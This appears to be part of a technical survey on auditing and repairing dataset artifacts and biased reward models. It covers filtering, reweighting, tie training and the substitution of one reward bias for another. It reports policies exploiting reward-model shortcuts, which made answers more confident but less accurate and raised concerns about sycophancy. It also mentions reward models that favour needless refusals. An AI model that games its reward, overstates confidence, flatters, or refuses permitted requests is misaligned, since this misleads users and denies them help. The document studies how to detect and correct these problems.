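If a dataset lacks a kind of example, such as one where the better response corrects a mistaken user, only new data can supply it. Collecting new data is usually the most expensive repair, and it can introduce its own artifacts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that artifacts are more likely when the responses come from only a few models. It compared pairs whose responses always came from the same two models with pairs drawn from a larger pool. Training behaved very differently on the two datasets, and the paper attributes the difference to extra systematic signals in the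 two-model data.

Correcting for bias during training keeps every example, which is useful when the same pairs contain both a bias and a real preference. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden factors generate each text, and train the reward model only on factors that are independent of a known nuisance such as length. This also discards any merit that varies with length. They prove that, under certain conditions, the factors every annotator relies on can be recovered even if nobody has identified the nuisance. One condition is that the annotators don't all share a bias, since a shared bias would look just like a real preference.

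### The case against relying on balance

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that developers can find the right amount of balancing. If only single words are balanced, a model can still exploit combinations of words, but balancing every combination would leave it nothing to learn. They leave open whether an intermediate amount could remove the artifacts and keep the task learnable.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's practical evidence comes from benchmarks whose makers had filtered out easy examples. Early models scored 59% on SWAG, 47% on HellaSwag and 79% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Larger models later reached 86%, 93% and 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky see an arms race in which stronger models find subtler correlations. The scores fit that view, but would also have risen if the larger models were better at common-sense reasoning.

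Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested whether balanced data produces unbiased models. They used MultiNLI, SNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing), because no single word should reveal the label in these tasks. They used an optimiser to weight each training example so that, for thousands of words at once, the examples containing each word would be spread evenly across the labels. This reduced the average imbalance in three datasets but increased it in MultiNLI, which they then left out.

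They also checked 200 random two-word phrases in each remaining dataset. The figures below are the average gap between the label shares of examples containing a word or phrase and the label shares of the whole dataset:

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Phrases, before | Phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
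| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Balancing the words had made the phrases more lopsided, so a model could still learn much the same bias from phrases.

To test the models, Serrano and colleagues took the words most strongly tied to a label and compared accuracy on test examples where a word appeared with its usual label and examples where it appeared with a different one. An unbiased model should do equally well on both. For RoBERTa-large trained on the original SNLI or QQP data, the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one was below 10⁻¹⁶. After reweighting, it was still at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. On QNLI, the evidence of bias was weak before reweighting and disappeared afterwards. But small networks with no pretraining remained clearly biased on all three datasets, so pretraining text can't be the only cause.

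The bias probably shrank, but these probabilities don't show by how much, because they measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the bias. Examples with unusual labels might also be harder or mislabelled, which could explain some of the remaining difference.

The word "nobody" illustrates the limits of reweighting. In SNLI's training data, it appears in 2,368 examples labelled as contradictions and only 13 with other labels. To give contradictions a third of the total weight, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. The model would still have only 13 different examples of "nobody" without a contradiction label, which is little to generalise from.

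### Making the bias stronger

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that filtering makes the remaining bias harder to study. To find out whether a training method can overcome bias, they propose training on examples that follow a dataset's biases and testing on examples that go against them. One way they sort the examples is to group similar ones and pick out those whose label is in the minority within their group.

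When they did this to MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the ordinary test set fell only slightly, from 90.4% to about 88%. On test examples that went against the biases, it fell from 71.9% to 50.5%. Training on a random set of the same size caused no such drop. On HANS, accuracy on the examples where the shortcuts fail fell from 56.5% to 2.9%.

Restoring a fifth of the removed counterexamples, or about 4% of MultiNLI's original training set, recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy. Further examples helped less, and even restoring 70% did not recover all of it. Two standard methods for reducing bias, applied without restoring any examples, gained less than a point on MultiNLI. A developer whose data contains almost no counterexamples should therefore probably collect some before trying to correct the bias in training.

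Reif and Schwartz's split is a test of training methods, to use alongside a dataset's normal training and test sets. They don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose.

### Where filtering helped

AFLite, a filtering algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, needs no list of suspected features. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe how it works:

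1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of the data, set that sample aside, and use the model to convert every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
3. Calculate how often the classifiers got each example right. Remove the most predictable examples, then repeat from step 2 with those that remain.

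The process stops when too few examples exceed a chosen level of predictability or the dataset reaches a minimum size. Repeated filtering leaves a dataset that is harder for RoBERTa, which scored 62.6% on SNLI after the full procedure, compared with 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in one round with a single model.

A milder setting reduced SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000. Models trained on the filtered data did better on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail:

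| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 examples | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 182,000 examples kept by AFLite | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

This is good evidence that the filter reduced reliance on shortcuts, because the filtering did not use HANS. But the constituent result varied widely between training runs, and results on other outside tests were mixed. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9% on sentences that test who did what to whom.

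The stricter setting left 92,000 examples. Accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, and human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. It could also concentrate labelling errors, because wrong labels are hard to predict. If 2% of SNLI's labels were wrong and all the mislabelled examples survived, they would make up 12% of the filtered set.

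Filtering can also do more harm than good. Le Bras and colleagues kept the 40% of the ImageNet photo collection that was hardest to predict and trained an image classifier on it. The classifier scored 10.4% on a set of unusually difficult photos, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on all the photos.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing and filtering can remove some artifacts and help models generalise, but they object to expecting these methods to remove every artifact. The AFLite results are compatible with that view, so a developer has reason to try filtering but not to assume that a filtered dataset is free of artifacts.

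### When removing one bias strengthens another

Repairing a reward model carries an additional risk, because training pushes a policy towards whatever still earns a high score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting one bias can shift this pressure to another. This can happen when a reward model rewards several surface features that are correlated with each other and partly informative about quality. Developers may miss the shift because they usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, while the policy learns to write different ones.

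For example, suppose a reward model gives weight w_L to length and w_C to confident wording. Across the original policy's responses, both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of ρ. Under the formula for ideal training with a KL penalty of strength λ, the averages change by

length: (w_L + ρw_C)/λ

confidence: (w_C + ρw_L)/λ

Suppose w_L = 1, w_C = 0.5 and λ = 1, and that ρ = −0.5 because longer responses tend to hedge more. Training then increases length by 0.75 but doesn't change confidence, because the reward for length offsets the reward for confidence. If the developers remove the reward for length, training shortens responses by 0.25, as intended, but also raises confidence by 0.5.

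If ρ were 0 instead, confidence would rise by 0.5 with or without the correction, so the correction would not have caused the rise. The reward model is the same for both values of ρ. A benchmark of fixed responses can't distinguish the two values, because ρ describes what the policy writes.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four starting policies for which a correction gets identical results on any benchmark of fixed responses, even one with access to the true reward. After training, the outcomes differ:

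- The true reward rises and no other bias changes.
- The true reward rises, but another bias changes too.
- The true reward fails to rise and another bias changes, which they call bias substitution.
- The true reward falls without a change in another bias, which they call overcorrection.

Measuring the true reward and the other biases in the trained policies is provably enough to tell these outcomes apart. In practice, developers have to estimate the true reward, for example from accuracy on questions with known answers.

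To demonstrate substitution, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each version with four random seeds. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU stayed the same, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and predicted less reliably whether its answers were correct.

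Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes, though the mechanism is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes the policy sound more confident. But some of the lost accuracy may have come directly from brevity, since a shorter response leaves less room to work out an answer.

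Correlations between biases don't always lead to substitution. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, a length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, even though it might have favored these shorter responses.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that removes the trend between length and score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original bias for or against length. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. The pooled correlation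 had hidden opposite biases. One model's accuracy in choosing the best of several mathematics solutions also fell by 3.6 points.

They found no published method with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Of the 30 works they surveyed, five had at least one setting in which the true reward fell, counting two failures from the survey's own retests. Another 12 reported improved policies but did not track other biases closely enough, and the remaining 13 did not measure the effect on policies. Nobody has shown that any of the 30 corrections worked without side effects, though this doesn't mean that they all failed.

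### Training on ties

Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in a feature that shouldn't matter. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) develops the method after analysing how models trained with methods such as DPO come to rely on such features. A feature may be more common in chosen responses, or correlated with something people value. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) explains that models can come to rely on these features even with unlimited data and no wrong labels.

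The developers label each tie by the toss of a coin. If m is the difference between the scores that a model gives the two responses, the expected loss on the tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2, so training pushes the two scores together. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that in the simplified model behind the theory, this affects only features that differ between the tied responses. Training on ties can therefore preserve preferences about content, whereas rebalancing may discard or outweigh examples that contain them.

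In the Skywork pairs, a 65.5% win rate implied a bonus of up to 0.64 for structure. If developers added one tie for every such pair, the structured answer would win 57.75% of the combined pairs, and the implied bonus would drop to 0.31. Nine ties per original pair would reduce it to 0.06, but no number of ties would remove it completely.

Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce reliance on irrelevant features, but the proof covers a simplified type of policy and relies on an assumption about training stability. Finding real ties is the harder problem. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, one participant accepts that if developers can judge only whether responses look equally good on careful inspection, ties can't correct a bias that also fools careful inspectors. Ties can still reduce reliance on features that would fool only hasty inspectors.

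In a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) address which ties to use. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then pick the ties to which it gives the most unequal scores, because ties it already scores equally need no correction.

The researchers tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determined the better choice, while seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, were associated with the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, with misleading emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties. The researchers could build ties easily because they had planted the irrelevant features themselves. Ties for a bias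 such as flattery would be much harder to build.

### Reweighting preference pairs

Developers can also give less weight to pairs that seem to teach a shortcut. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) identifies these pairs during training. It uses simple rules to strip formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the chosen response while trying to preserve its content. If this greatly changes the reward model's preference, the pair gets less weight. For example, if the chosen response leads by 1.2 points before the edit and 0.9 afterwards, the change is 0.3 and the weight drops from 1 to 0.7. A reversed preference adds a further penalty, but the weight never falls below 0.1. The edited responses are used only for this test, not as training examples.

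Liu and colleagues trained reward models on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter one, which is still no better than guessing. Accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed.

A fixed list of suspicious pairs can do harm. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on hard comparisons, worse than with no correction. A reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts at that stage, so its outputs are a poor guide to which pairs will teach it those shortcuts.

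*Patterning in Practice* instead estimates how each training pair affects performance on a benchmark. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to a training pair z is

χ_z(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

where ℓ_z is the loss on that pair and L is the average training loss. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If versions that fit pair z unusually well also do badly on hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should make the model worse at them.

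The researchers wanted a higher loss on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and a lower loss on its hard ones, and solved for the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that should produce both. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs got negative weights, so they swapped the labels of those pairs. They then trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the reweighted data.

Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The overall average fell by only 0.4 points, which hid a serious failure. Accuracy on easy comparisons for sensitive-sounding requests that a model should answer dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%.

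The researchers traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals, but they also reward length, so correcting for length can also weaken that lesson. A second version with separate targets for each type of prompt raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points, but its RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first version.

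### The second audit

After a repair, the auditor should repeat the whole audit, including the tests that the original dataset passed. At least one test should have played no part in the repair. HANS met this condition for AFLite. The evidence for the susceptibility method is weaker, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

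The easiest way to guarantee an independent test is to set one aside before the repair begins. It should be a different kind of test from the one that guided the repair, not a random split of the repaired data. If developers balanced single words, for example, the auditor could test phrases or train a language model on part of the input.

The auditor also needs two models to compare with the one trained on the repaired data. If the repair removed 40% of the examples, the first is trained on a random 60% of the original data, to measure how much of any change comes from having less data. The second is trained on all the original data, to judge whether the repair was worth making.

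The second audit of a reward model has to test how the model affects a policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the reward model to choose the best of several responses, or running a short period of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They suggest comparing correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy before and after the correction, and reporting the differences. They also advise reporting any change in the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty, even though no ranking changes.

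If the repaired dataset fails the independent test and the developers use the result to adjust the repair, that test is no longer independent, and the next audit will need a new one.
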